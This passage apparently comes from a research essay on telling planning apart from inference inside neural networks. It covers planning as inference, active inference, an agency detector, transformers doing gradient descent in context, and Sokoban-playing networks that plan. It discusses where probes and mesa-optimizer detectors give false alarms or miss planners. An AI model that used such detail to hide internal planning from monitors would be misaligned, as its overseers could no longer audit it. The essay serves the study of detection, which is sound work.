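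Very simple processes count as optimization under these theorems. Jordan and colleagues' result also covers plain diffusion, so a drop of ink spreading through a glass of water follows a steepest descent too. A test that treats descent on some objective in the space of distributions as a warning sign would therefore also flag the ink. Unlike the ink, the sampler computes a score, but it never computes the divergence that the theorems describe.

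### Planning as inference

So far, the score has measured how well an explanation fits the evidence. Planning as inference uses the same algorithm, with actions in place of explanations.

Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treats actions as hidden variables with their own prior probabilities. The planner assumes that it will reach the goal within a set number of steps and calculates the posterior over the actions that lead there. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, describe the same idea for rewards in general. The agent assumes that its actions will bring reward, then works backwards to the actions that make this assumption most plausible.

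The assumption needs a probability attached to it. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a variable that is true when an action was good and sets its probability to the exponential of the action's utility u:

P(good | action) = exp(u(action))

Utilities must not be positive here, because a probability cannot exceed one, but subtracting the highest utility from all of them fixes that without changing the result. Conditioning on "good" with Bayes' rule then gives

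P(action | good) ∝ P(action) × exp(u(action))

Suppose a crew can replace valve A, with utility 0, or valve B, with utility −ln 4, about −1.386. The two exponentials are 1 and 0.25. If both actions are equally likely beforehand,

P(replace A | good) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8

A Metropolis sampler run on these two actions always accepts a move from B to A and accepts a move from A to B a quarter of the time. It uses the same ratios as the sampler used to diagnose the leak, but its output is a decision about which valve to replace.

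The equivalence extends to plans with many steps. When each action has only one possible result, Levine shows that the probability of a feasible plan, given that every step was good, is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the plan with the highest total reward is also the most probable. Belief propagation works here too, with messages that run backwards from the end of the plan and carry the probability that all the remaining steps will be good. The logarithms of these messages are softened versions of the value functions that reinforcement learning uses to rank states and actions. The 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B that the cavity sent back in the valve chain were likelihoods, but two numbers in the same position in a planner could be exponentiated values.

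A planner has no single correct temperature, unlike a diagnosis, for which Bayes' rule requires temperature 1. At temperature 1, the crew replaces the worse valve one time in five. As the temperature falls towards zero, the planner approaches standard optimal control, which always takes the best action. But halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every utility, so an investigator who doesn't know the scale of the utilities can't learn much from the temperature either.

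Researchers have used the correspondence in practice in both directions. *A Bayesian view on motor control and planning* describes it as identifying cost with negative log probability, which allows optimization methods to solve inference problems and vice versa.

### Two identical records

An investigator who recorded every step of the diagnosis sampler and the planning sampler, but did not know what their states stood for, could not tell the two apart, because the records would be statistically identical. A test of the update rule alone therefore cannot show whether a process is planning. Better instruments would not help, because the records already include every step.

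The diagnosis sampler conditions on a damp patch that the inspector has already seen, whereas the planning sampler conditions on a good outcome that has not happened and that its own output may help bring about.

Finding that a system conditions on a desirable outcome is still not enough to show that it is planning. Suppose that replacing valve A always stops a leak, replacing valve B stops it a quarter of the time, and a crew is equally likely to do either. Someone asks a Predictor, "If tomorrow's repair succeeds, which valve will the crew have replaced?" The correct answer is valve A, with probability 0.8. The Predictor has to condition on success to find this, as a planner would, but the inference is benign because it only answers a question about the crew. If an engineer then connects the Predictor's output to the crew's work orders, the combined system plans, even though the Predictor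 itself has not changed. A test for hidden agency therefore also has to check how the output is used.

In some models of the brain, one system uses closely related forms of inference for perception and planning. *Forward and Backward Inference in Spatial Cognition* uses a single probabilistic model both to estimate where an animal is and to plan its route to a goal. Botvinick and Toussaint discuss simulations in which repeated cycles of planning inference are equivalent, under certain conditions, to a standard model of perceptual decisions, where evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. The activity of simulated units representing possible policies rose towards a threshold, much as the activity of real neurons does during judgements about the direction of motion.

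More recent work makes a similar connection for stable patterns of activity. According to *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, dynamics like those in circuits that track an animal's head direction could instead infer whole sequences of actions. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* discusses recurrent networks that learned to plan routes and that hold a finished plan as a stable pattern. If a probe finds a network settling into such a pattern over repeated updates, the pattern could equally be a plan or an estimate of where something is.

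### When outcomes are uncertain

Planning and inference are exactly equivalent only if actions have deterministic results. When results are random, plain conditioning gives bad plans, for a reason that is relevant to what a detector might look for.

Suppose the crew can clamp the pipe, which has a certain utility of −1, or weld it. The weld is perfect half the time, with utility 0, and bursts the pipe the other half, with utility −10. The average utility of welding is −5, so the crew should clamp. But conditioning on "good" compares different numbers:

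clamp: exp(−1) ≈ 0.37

weld: 0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(−10) ≈ 0.50

The planner then welds with probability 0.58. It conditions on a good outcome, which raises the probability of everything that would make one likely, including good luck. Given a weld and a good outcome, the probability of a burst pipe drops from one half to about 1 in 22,000. Levine describes such an agent as assuming it can influence the world's dynamics as well as its own actions.

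Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed, so that q can change the policy but not the probabilities of chance outcomes. The scores then depend on average utility, exp(−1) against exp(−5), and the planner clamps with probability 0.98. This is still variational inference, and the ELBO reduces to the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy.

A competent planner in an uncertain world therefore has to treat its own actions differently from every other unknown, whereas a diagnosis normally updates all the unknowns together. A detector could in principle look for this difference, but it would be weak evidence on its own, because harmless programs also hold parts of a model fixed, as ELPAC does when it refines the estimate for one patient. The detector would also miss a crude planner that treated its actions like any other unknown.

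*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes reinforcement learning as the problem of controlling an unknown system. The agent has to infer how the system behaves while it decides what to do, so an investigator should expect to find both kinds of search in the same network.

### Active inference

Active inference extends the connection into a theory of how organisms work. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an emerging framework in the brain sciences, which suggests that biological agents act to minimize a variational bound on model evidence. This bound is the variational free energy, or negative ELBO.

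In perception, the observation is fixed, and the organism lowers the free energy by changing its beliefs. That is the variational inference of the valve example. Action requires another quantity, because the observations that an action will produce have not arrived yet. The agent therefore scores each policy π by its expected free energy:

G(π) = −E[ln p′(o)] − (expected information gain)

The average is over the future observations o that the policy would probably produce, and p′ is a distribution over the observations that the agent prefers. *Planning as Inference* then gives each policy a probability proportional to exp(−γG(π)), where γ acts as an inverse temperature.

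Preferences enter through p′. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) represents them as a prior over future observations, in the same model as the dynamics and sensor readings, and needs no explicit reward function. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* similarly treats motivational drives as prior beliefs about how we will act.

Suppose the crew already knows that valve A leaks, and its preferences assign probability 0.8 to a dry wall and 0.2 to a damp one. Replacing either valve would yield no information, so G depends only on how much the crew prefers the outcome. Replacing A will produce a dry wall, so its G is −ln 0.8, about 0.22. Replacing B will leave the wall damp, so its G is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. The two values differ by ln 4, so with γ equal to 1 the crew replaces A with probability 0.8.

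This is a problem for probes that read out beliefs. The 0.8 assigned to a dry wall looks like a forecast but serves as a goal, and the wall may well be damp at the time. An investigator who decodes "dry wall, 0.8" from a network cannot tell from the number whether it is a prediction or a preference.

Because of the information term, an active inference agent may look for evidence, while the diagnosis programs only do benign inference from the fixed evidence that the inspector gives them. For example, if the crew gave one valve a 0.8 probability of being the leaking one and the other 0.2, opening a hatch that showed which one leaks would lower G by 0.50, the average information that the crew would gain.

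There is some dispute over how much active inference adds to planning as inference. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) classes many of the differences as notational, such as whether the inference is over single actions or whole plans. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent formulation from optimal control, in which estimation works on past measurements and control works on future actions. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes one version of active inference as a special case of control as inference, and attributes the remaining differences mainly to how each approach treats the desired distribution over outcomes. That distribution is what matters for detecting agency, because a system that only perceives has no use for it.

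### A detector based on active inference

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, March 2026) proposes detecting mesa-optimizers with ideas from this framework, though not expected free energy. It defines an ideal agent as a system that minimizes a weighted sum of terms for curiosity and empowerment, plus a term for inner optimizers that has no formula of its own. It counts any function close enough to this ideal as a mesa-optimizer.

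Kapelko introduces curiosity as a drive to seek out situations that the agent predicts badly, but the formula is −Σ p(x) ln q(x), where p is the actual distribution and q is the system's prediction. This is cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss of a predictor. Any system that learns to predict well minimizes it, including a language model during pretraining and a Predictor that works as its designers intended.

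The rest of the test depends on empowerment, which is the largest amount of information that a system's actions could carry about the future state of the world, over all possible ways of choosing those actions. (Kapelko adds empowerment to a quantity that the agent minimizes, so its weight would have to be negative for the agent to maximize empowerment, as intended.) If a crew acts only on reports above 0.9, some reports lead to a repair and others don't, so the reports could carry one bit of information about the outcome. This is true of both the inference program and the steering program, because empowerment depends on what effects the outputs could have, not on how a program selects them.

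The two programs therefore tie on empowerment, so the comparison depends on curiosity. If valve A leaks in 80% of such cases, the inference program prints 0.8 and has an average loss of 0.500, while the steering program prints 0.91 and has an average loss of 0.557. On these two terms, the harmless program is closer to the ideal agent than the program that steers the crew.

Kapelko's detector could escape this result because it compares objectives rather than the scores that programs achieve. It would assign reward functions to the system under test and to the ideal agent, then measure the distance between them with STARC, a family of metrics for comparing reward functions. It would then distinguish a system that seeks empowerment from one that merely has it. The comparison would depend heavily on the weights on curiosity and empowerment, which the proposal does not specify. If the weight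 on empowerment is small, the ideal agent is nearly a pure predictor.

The proposal includes no experiment. Its empirical support is a table that matches, by judgement, six common instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, to curiosity or empowerment, and Kapelko concedes that the definition rests on rather weak formal grounds. The larger difficulty is finding the system's reward function. Kapelko argues that if a system's behaviour is optimal for some objective, some reward function would produce the same behaviour. But such a function exists for any behaviour, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. To choose the right one, an investigator would already have to know whether the system wants anything, which is what they would be using the detector to find out.

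## Transformers that optimize while they predict

Engineers wrote most of the inference programs described so far, so an investigator can learn how they work by reading the code, which isn't possible with trained networks. Researchers have reported that some transformers, trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, run an optimization algorithm each time they make a prediction. These networks are an important case for agency detectors because training produced the optimization without anyone specifying it, yet its objective has nothing to do with outcomes.

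### Gradient descent in the forward pass

The reports are attempts to explain in-context learning, in which a model learns from the examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The overview *Context Collapse* (2026) describes two theoretical accounts. In one, the transformer's internal updates work like gradient descent, and in the other, the transformer infers a posterior over hidden tasks.

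In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) developed the gradient-descent account for next-token prediction. They hypothesized that a transformer builds a small model of the sequence it is reading, fits that model to the items so far by gradient descent, and uses it to predict the next item. All of this happens in the forward pass, the single run from input to output. The small model's parameters exist only in the network's activations.

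Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, and suppose that each number is w times the one before. Consecutive numbers give two pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the small model is y = wx. Half the summed squared error is

L(w) = ½[(2 − w)² + (4 − 2w)²] = 2.5(2 − w)²

The slope of this function is −5(2 − w), so a gradient step of size 0.1 gives

new w = w + 0.1 × 5(2 − w) = w + 0.5(2 − w)

Each step halves the gap between w and 2, so w goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The prediction for the number after 4 goes to 4, then 6, then 7, approaching 8.

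A single attention head can carry out the first of these steps. Attention compares the current item, the query, with a key for each earlier item, and adds up the values attached to those items according to how well they match. In linear attention, a simplified version, the weight on each value is just the product of query and key. Let the query be the current number, 4. In each pair, let the first number be the key and the second the value. Scaling by the step size gives

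0.1 × [(4 × 1) × 2 + (4 × 2) × 4] = 0.1 × (8 + 32) = 4

This equals the prediction after one gradient step, but the head computed neither w nor the error. A probe for a stored objective would find only products and sums.

Von Oswald and colleagues prove that this match holds in general for vectors. They also show how a deeper network could do better by using most of its layers to rescale the current input, which is called preconditioning, and a final layer to take one gradient step. In the example, the ideal rescaling divides the query by 5, the sum of 1² and 2², to give 0.8. One step of size 1 then predicts 0.8 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 8, the correct answer.

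The two accounts of in-context learning are compatible, because gradient descent can be a method for finding the peak of a posterior. Suppose that w has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise in each observation also has variance 1. The most probable w then minimizes L(w) + ½w², which gives 10/6, or about 1.67. Gradient descent on this penalized error therefore leads to the peak of the posterior. Von Oswald and colleagues likewise describe the algorithm they found as inference of the most probable model. This inference is a search over explanations, in which the candidates are values of w and the evidence is the sequence so far.

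### Evidence from trained networks

Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from three kinds of simulated system: linear systems with a fully visible state, linear systems with a partly hidden state, and nonlinear systems. They drew a new rule for every sequence, so a network had to infer the rule from the context instead of memorizing one.

The clearest result came from a single layer of linear attention whose inputs were already arranged in pairs. Its trained weights had the structure the theory predicts, and its error matched that of one gradient step with a tuned step size and starting point. For deeper linear networks, a formula with 16 parameters per head instead of 3,200 reproduced the trained network almost without loss. Von Oswald and colleagues concede that this formula is hard to interpret as optimization, so they also used linear probes. Both the next item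 and the rescaled input became easier to decode in successive layers and as the context grew.

Standard transformers receive one item at a time, so they have to build the pairs themselves. After training, a probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. When part of the state was hidden, it could recover several earlier items, which the network would then need according to the theory. Networks with three and seven attention layers also improved with context almost exactly as three and seven steps of the theoretical algorithm did. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the networks.

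A rival explanation is the induction head, a circuit that finds the most similar earlier item and copies what followed it. Given 1, 2, 4, it would pick 2 as the nearest match to 4 and predict another 4. In simulations, this matching got worse as the number of dimensions grew, while least squares hardly changed. Matching also depends on strongly nonlinear attention, but in the trained networks every attention layer after the first behaved almost linearly when the inputs had many dimensions.

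Some of the evidence comes from a mistake the trained networks made when the researchers gave them regression problems as a list of inputs and labels, a format that was new to them. The networks improved as they read more examples, but they paired every item with the next one, including each label with the unrelated input that followed. If the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) arrive as 1, 2, 2, 4, this adds a false pair, (2, 2). Least squares on all three pairs gives a w of 14/9, about 1.56, instead of 2. An ordinary least-squares program that used the same pairing had a similar error curve, and fine-tuning a single separator token to go between examples improved the networks considerably. As with coordinate ascent, the systematic error has a benign cause, here a pairing rule that the network learned in pretraining.

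The evidence is strongest for the one-layer network, where the weights fit the theory. For full transformers, it rests more on matching errors and on probes. The probes show that the next item becomes easier to decode with depth, but this is weak support on its own because almost any network that refines its prediction layer by layer would show the same pattern. The rescaled input is better evidence because it is a more specific prediction. A more direct test would alter the fitted model inside a full transformer and check whether the prediction changes to match. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated sequences are far from language and that the phenomenon needs more study outside this controlled setting.

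### When training finds a gradient step

A network that can represent a gradient step may still not learn one. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* studies this for one layer of linear attention. Each sequence has its own diagonal matrix, and each item is the previous one multiplied by that matrix. The diagonal entries have absolute value 1, so the coordinates keep the same magnitude throughout the sequence.

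The paper proves that training converges to one step of gradient descent on the least-squares error, starting from zero, if the distribution of the first item meets a condition on its moments (averages of products and powers of its coordinates). The condition holds if the coordinates are independent with mean zero and finite moments, so a normal distribution qualifies. The proof assumes that the layer's weights start with a simple diagonal structure, but simulations with random starting weights ended with a similar structure.

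A network can learn this step and still predict badly. If the first item comes from a normal distribution, the trained layer's prediction is on average only one fifth of the correct value, even with a very long context. The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. A sequence whose items have size |x| needs a step of 1/x² on the average error, but the layer has one step size for all sequences. Training minimizes squared error, which large items dominate, so after training on long sequences the step size is

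E[x⁴] / E[x⁶] = 3σ⁴ / 15σ⁶ = 1 / (5σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the first item. When x² equals σ², one step covers a fifth of the distance. The problem disappears if every sequence starts with a single nonzero coordinate of the same size, because one step size then suits them all.

When the condition does not hold, the trained layer does not generally perform plain gradient descent. The paper proves this for sequences that all start with a vector of ones, and in simulations of that case the learned weights looked more like a preconditioned step. *Context Collapse* reports a similar theorem by Ahn and colleagues, in which the optimal transformer takes a single step of preconditioned gradient descent.

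A detector built to recognize plain gradient descent might therefore flag one of these layers and miss another, even though both do the same job, neither searches over outcomes, and they differ only in their training data.

### Doubts about language models

The evidence that transformers learn in context by gradient descent is weaker for models trained on ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in the language model LLaMa-7B. The two methods changed the model's output distribution differently, and how they compared depended on the dataset, the model and the number of examples. They concluded that the equivalence of the two methods remains an open hypothesis.

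They also criticized earlier work for training models explicitly to learn in context and for relying on hand-constructed weights unlike those of real language models. The first criticism applies less to the 2023 experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, which trained networks only to predict the next item. But each simulated sequence in those experiments followed a new rule, so the networks had to fit a model to the context to predict well. Predicting ordinary text requires this less consistently.

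The forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* makes this claim about GPT models. It notes that gradient descent inside GPT would be a very clear example of a mesa-optimizer, and a surprising one given the architecture. In its example, a prompt gives the capitals of France, England and Spain, then asks for the capital of Germany. It is hard to see what small model GPT would fit here. Nothing in the prompt implies "Berlin", which the model has to know already, so the examples mainly show which question to answer. The Bayesian account seems to describe this more naturally, as inference about the task.

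### Networks that match the posterior

The Bayesian account is difficult to test on text because nobody knows the correct posterior. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) therefore built tasks in which they could calculate it exactly. They start from the standard result that, with unlimited data and capacity, a network minimizes the usual training loss for predictors by averaging the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. So a well-trained predictor should behave as if it does Bayesian inference, whatever its architecture. The experiments tested how close small transformers, most with about 2.7 million parameters, come to this ideal.

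In one task, the network had to learn a hidden one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols. Each example rules out one answer for the symbols still to come, so after 16 examples four answers remain, each with probability 0.25, which is two bits of uncertainty. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible mappings, far too many to memorize. On new mappings, the network's uncertainty differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits.

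Another task used a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The system had five states and five symbols, and the start of each sequence specified the transition and emission probabilities. The correct method is the forward algorithm, which passes messages in one direction along a chain like the one in the valve example. At the training length of 20 steps, the average error in the uncertainty of the transformer's predictions was 0.000075 bits. Two different distributions can have the same uncertainty, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions and found a KL divergence of about 0.0001 from the correct one.

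Transformers also solved a retrieval task perfectly and came fairly close to the exact posterior predictions in linear regression, with a KL divergence of 0.034.

The researchers tested whether the network had learned a general procedure by running it on hidden Markov sequences of 30 and 50 steps. They also trained a variant without attention in its top two layers. The table gives the average error in bits.

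| Sequence length | Full transformer | No attention in the top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 | 0.00157 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

The variant fit the training length well but failed badly at 50 steps, given that uncertainty about five options cannot exceed 2.32 bits. The full transformer's error grew smoothly, with no jump after step 20. Agarwal and colleagues take this as strong evidence for a recursive algorithm that does not depend on position. That seems plausible, but the error at 50 steps was about 380 times the error at 20, so the network had learned an approximation. The precision also depended on the training setup. In a comparison between architectures, a transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task.

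In the mapping task, Agarwal and colleagues also removed parts of the network one at a time. Removing any whole layer raised the error more than tenfold. One attention head in the first layer mattered far more than the other heads, while many later heads were partly redundant. The researchers call the first-layer head the "hypothesis-frame head" because its keys give each symbol its own nearly independent direction. Later layers then narrow their attention to the symbols that the evidence has not ruled out.

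A probe for internal search could easily react to this pattern. The network represents a set of candidates, weights some more than others, and narrows the set over successive layers. A planner that discards bad moves might look much the same. But in the mapping task, the network rules out a symbol because an earlier example has already used it, not because choosing it would have a bad effect.

The ablations show which parts the computation needs, but they do not fully identify the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues limit their central claim to the function from inputs to outputs, and they leave open whether similar structures appear in large models trained on natural text.

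### The dispute over the label

Von Oswald and colleagues call their process mesa-optimization to emphasize that it was produced by training rather than built into the architecture. They present it as a concrete toy model of what Hubinger and colleagues described in theory.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, accept that in-context regression optimizes a loss but deny that this "constitute[s] agentic behavior". They take agentic behaviour to involve a complicated sequence of actions to accomplish a goal. A transformer that fits w to a sequence has no such goal and produces only a prediction. They contrast in-context regression with a network that plans moves in the puzzle game Sokoban, which they present as an agentic mesa-optimizer.

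Commenters on an online alignment forum made a similar objection to the 2023 results. They argued that much of the worry about mesa-optimizers concerns search over outcomes, whereas these transformers only improve the fit of a model to data. Defenders of the label replied that the 2019 definition requires a search and an objective, but the objective doesn't have to concern outcomes. If it did, they argued, the gradient descent that trains neural networks would not count as an optimizer either.

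Another commenter doubted that the transformers meet even the 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The transformers compute one function that happens to match a gradient step on squared error. They contain no general method for taking gradients, so nobody could redirect them to a different objective. If the objective were absolute error, the first step in the example would move w by 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, and doubling both labels would not change that step. The linear attention head's output is proportional to the labels, so it would double, whatever step size was chosen.

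The commenter argued that without some such requirement the label would apply to every program, because any program maximizes some function. But it is unclear how flexible an optimizer has to be. Someone asked in reply whether a circuit that could switch between three error measures would qualify, and suggested that there may be no sharp cutoff. The criterion also seems to miss what matters most for safety. A general-purpose curve fitter can accept many objectives and remain harmless, while a program that steers toward replacing valve A, and can pursue nothing else, would not count as an optimizer.

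A separate exchange between alignment researchers offers a better term. One described pretraining as finding a mesa-optimizer that does induction in context, meaning that it generalizes from the data it has seen so far. Another hesitated to use the word "mesa-optimizer" and proposed distinguishing mesa-optimizers from "mere mesa-induction". The first accepted the new term, explaining that induction is a restricted type of optimization and that the original remark was not meant to imply agency. Their disagreement was mainly about what the word "mesa-optimizer" suggests.

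The researcher who proposed the distinction also conceded that good reasoning involves agency in principle, especially when time is limited. A program with a few seconds to diagnose 40 valves should first examine the combinations most likely to improve its answer. It then selects its own computations for their effects, but only those on its accuracy. The same researcher was not convinced that evidence of language models planning ahead is a sign of agency, because such planning could still serve only to predict. For instance, a model predicting a rhyming couplet may need to anticipate the final word before reaching it.

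In the 2023 results, training produced an internal optimization algorithm in a single layer of linear attention. This weakens one reason for dismissing hidden optimizers, the belief that training would never find such an algorithm in practice. But a network that fits w to past data provides almost no evidence about whether training also tends to produce objectives that concern outcomes. An auditor who treats "mesa-optimizer" as a synonym for "hidden agent" would still have to report that layer as a detection.

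## A network that plans in the game Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues contrast in-context regression with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. The network searches internally over moves and their effects on the boxes, so an agency detector should flag it. But much of the evidence that it plans would also appear in a network that only infers.

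### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves one square at a time and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.29 million parameters, using a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three layers, runs through all of them three times before each move, and carries its internal state over to the next move. In each layer, this state consists of 32 channels, each a grid of numbers that correspond to squares on the game board.

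The training method was reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to reward. The network lost 0.1 points for each step, gained 1 point for putting a box on a target, lost 1 point for removing it, and gained 10 for finishing the level. Solving a four-box level in 30 moves therefore earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. After two billion steps, the network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a medium-difficulty set. Nobody had given it a planning algorithm or a simulator of the game. Unlike the Predictor's training score, this network's reward depended on what its own moves did to the boxes.

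### Reading a plan from the activations

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined a plan as a sequence of future actions. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They found strong evidence of a plan but very little evidence of search.

The best probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it, if any. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed moves and false predictions, was 86.4%. The probe could predict about 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

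The researchers then edited the activations at a box's square until the probe indicated a different direction. The box moved in that direction 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures involved pushes that would obviously have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. A similar probe for the player's own movements had an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits based on it succeeded only 20.7% of the time, even by the lenient measure. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the network uses the information the probe decodes.

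The plan also improved with more computation. Six "thinking steps", in which the network saw the same image while the game was paused, raised its success rate by 4.7%. It solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the network put the first box on a target about four steps too early in those levels.

The network sometimes gained thinking time by walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its score by 0.1 points. Most of these cycles began in the first five steps of a level, and six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the early ones. The decoded plan improved faster during cycles, by 0.96 percentage points of F1 per step compared with 0.60 at matched times outside them.

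The researchers also looked for values attached to separate plans but found none. A probe of a whole layer could recover the network's estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, but it probably did so by counting the squares that the player had yet to visit. The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

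In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained network of the same design. They required evidence that it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The decoded routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the network dropped some routes that turned out to be blocked. The evidence that it evaluates plans was qualitative and came from examples like these.

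The researchers had stronger evidence that plans affect actions. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same place, then edited the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and direct the player or a box onto the long one. Depending on the layer edited, the player took the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of trials, and the box did so in 56.2% to 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in about 30% of player trials and 4% to 32% of box trials, so a moderate success rate would be weak evidence without such a baseline.

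### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues returned to their network in 2025 and found they could read its plan without a probe. In 20 of its 96 channels, a high value on a square means a box there will later move in that channel's direction. Another ten channels do the same for the player, and 29 combine several directions. The paper calls these 59 the path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others up to 50, so the network can store two different pushes that will happen from the same square at different times.

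To test this interpretation, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

Editing the channels for box movement changed the network's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases. Editing a group of channels that hold only the next move succeeded in 99.7% of cases, but this is weak evidence of planning, since a network that didn't plan would also need to store its next move somewhere.

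The network builds the route using small tables of weights, called kernels, which update each square from its neighbours. Some kernels place the first activations next to boxes and targets. Others extend these activations one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. If a box has to travel six squares along an open corridor, the two ends can meet after three rounds of updates. This is much like message passing along a chain, with information arriving from both directions.

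Walls contribute negative values. When a route runs into a wall, the negative value travels back along the route and erases it, which leaves room for an alternative. To block this, the researchers made the negative values positive. The neighbouring part of the route then survived in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range ones.

If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is active. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the two directions left both active.

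Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations also work somewhat like a value function. Targets supply positive values, obstacles supply negative ones, and the network makes the move with the strongest activation. But the activations don't include a penalty for each step, so the network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects first.

The researchers exposed this difference by writing two unfinished routes into the network's state, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, although its six extra pushes lowered the score by 0.6 points. When the long route had three squares to go and the short one had two, the network chose the short one.

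The researchers also tested the network on boards much larger than those in training, after replacing its final layer, which accepts only one board size. On these boards, the activations faded before the two ends of a route could meet. Predictably, multiplying the kernels that maintain the internal state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before the change. Larger factors could leave it stuck on a wrong route.

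The paper concludes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, which seems fair if the term means a trained network that finds actions by working out where they lead. It is less clear that the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' requirement of an explicitly represented objective, because its preference for short routes is implicit in how fast routes grow, and no one has found a score for a complete plan. Four other training runs produced similar structures, but the researchers cannot explain how the network switches between boxes or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

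### Inferring another player's route

Suppose a second network infers another player's future moves in Sokoban. It searches over explanations of the player's behavior, and its predictions have no effect on the game. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained networks to make such predictions using up to 50,000 recorded steps. One of the players was MuZero, a program that plans explicitly. Given the current board and move, the network predicted all of MuZero's next five moves correctly 40% of the time. Access to MuZero's plan raised this to 87%.

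The study measured only how accurate these predictors were, so any claim about what they contain is an inference. The table sorts the Sokoban evidence by whether such a network could be expected to show it too.

| Evidence from the Sokoban network | Bears on | Would a route-inferring network show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable future moves and competing routes | Iterative inference or planning | Yes |
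| Gradual refinement, better answers with more steps | Iterative inference or planning | Yes, if it works iteratively |
| Return to a good route after an edit ends | Iterative inference or planning | Yes, if it keeps rereading the board |
| Edits to the route that change the moves made | Search over outcomes | Only as a changed forecast |
| Values that spread from targets and obstacles | Search over outcomes | Possibly, as the other player's values |
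| Pacing at a cost to gain time | Search over outcomes | No, it has no moves to spend |

Networks that solve pictures of mazes support the second row. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained networks to mark the shortest path in pictures of 9 by 9 mazes. The correct answers were fixed labels, and nothing moved through the maze. The networks solved about half of a set of 13 by 13 mazes with 20 iterations, and over 70% with 25. A later network, described in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), trained on 9 by 9 mazes with 30 iterations and then solved a far larger maze with 10,000.

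The maze networks gained far more from extra steps than the Sokoban player did, so a detector that scored this gain would probably rank the harmless maze networks above the Sokoban player. It would also miss some planners. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a Sokoban network with no memory between moves. A probe could read the network's future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%, but the network recomputed its plan from scratch at every move and so could not improve it over time.

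The Sokoban network usually returned to a good route when the researchers stopped forcing it onto a poor plan. This may look like persistence towards a goal, but a network can also recover by working out the answer again from the same input. In the 2022 maze study, researchers replaced a network's internal state after 50 iterations with the state from a different maze. The versions with constant access to the original picture recovered this way and still reached nearly perfect accuracy.

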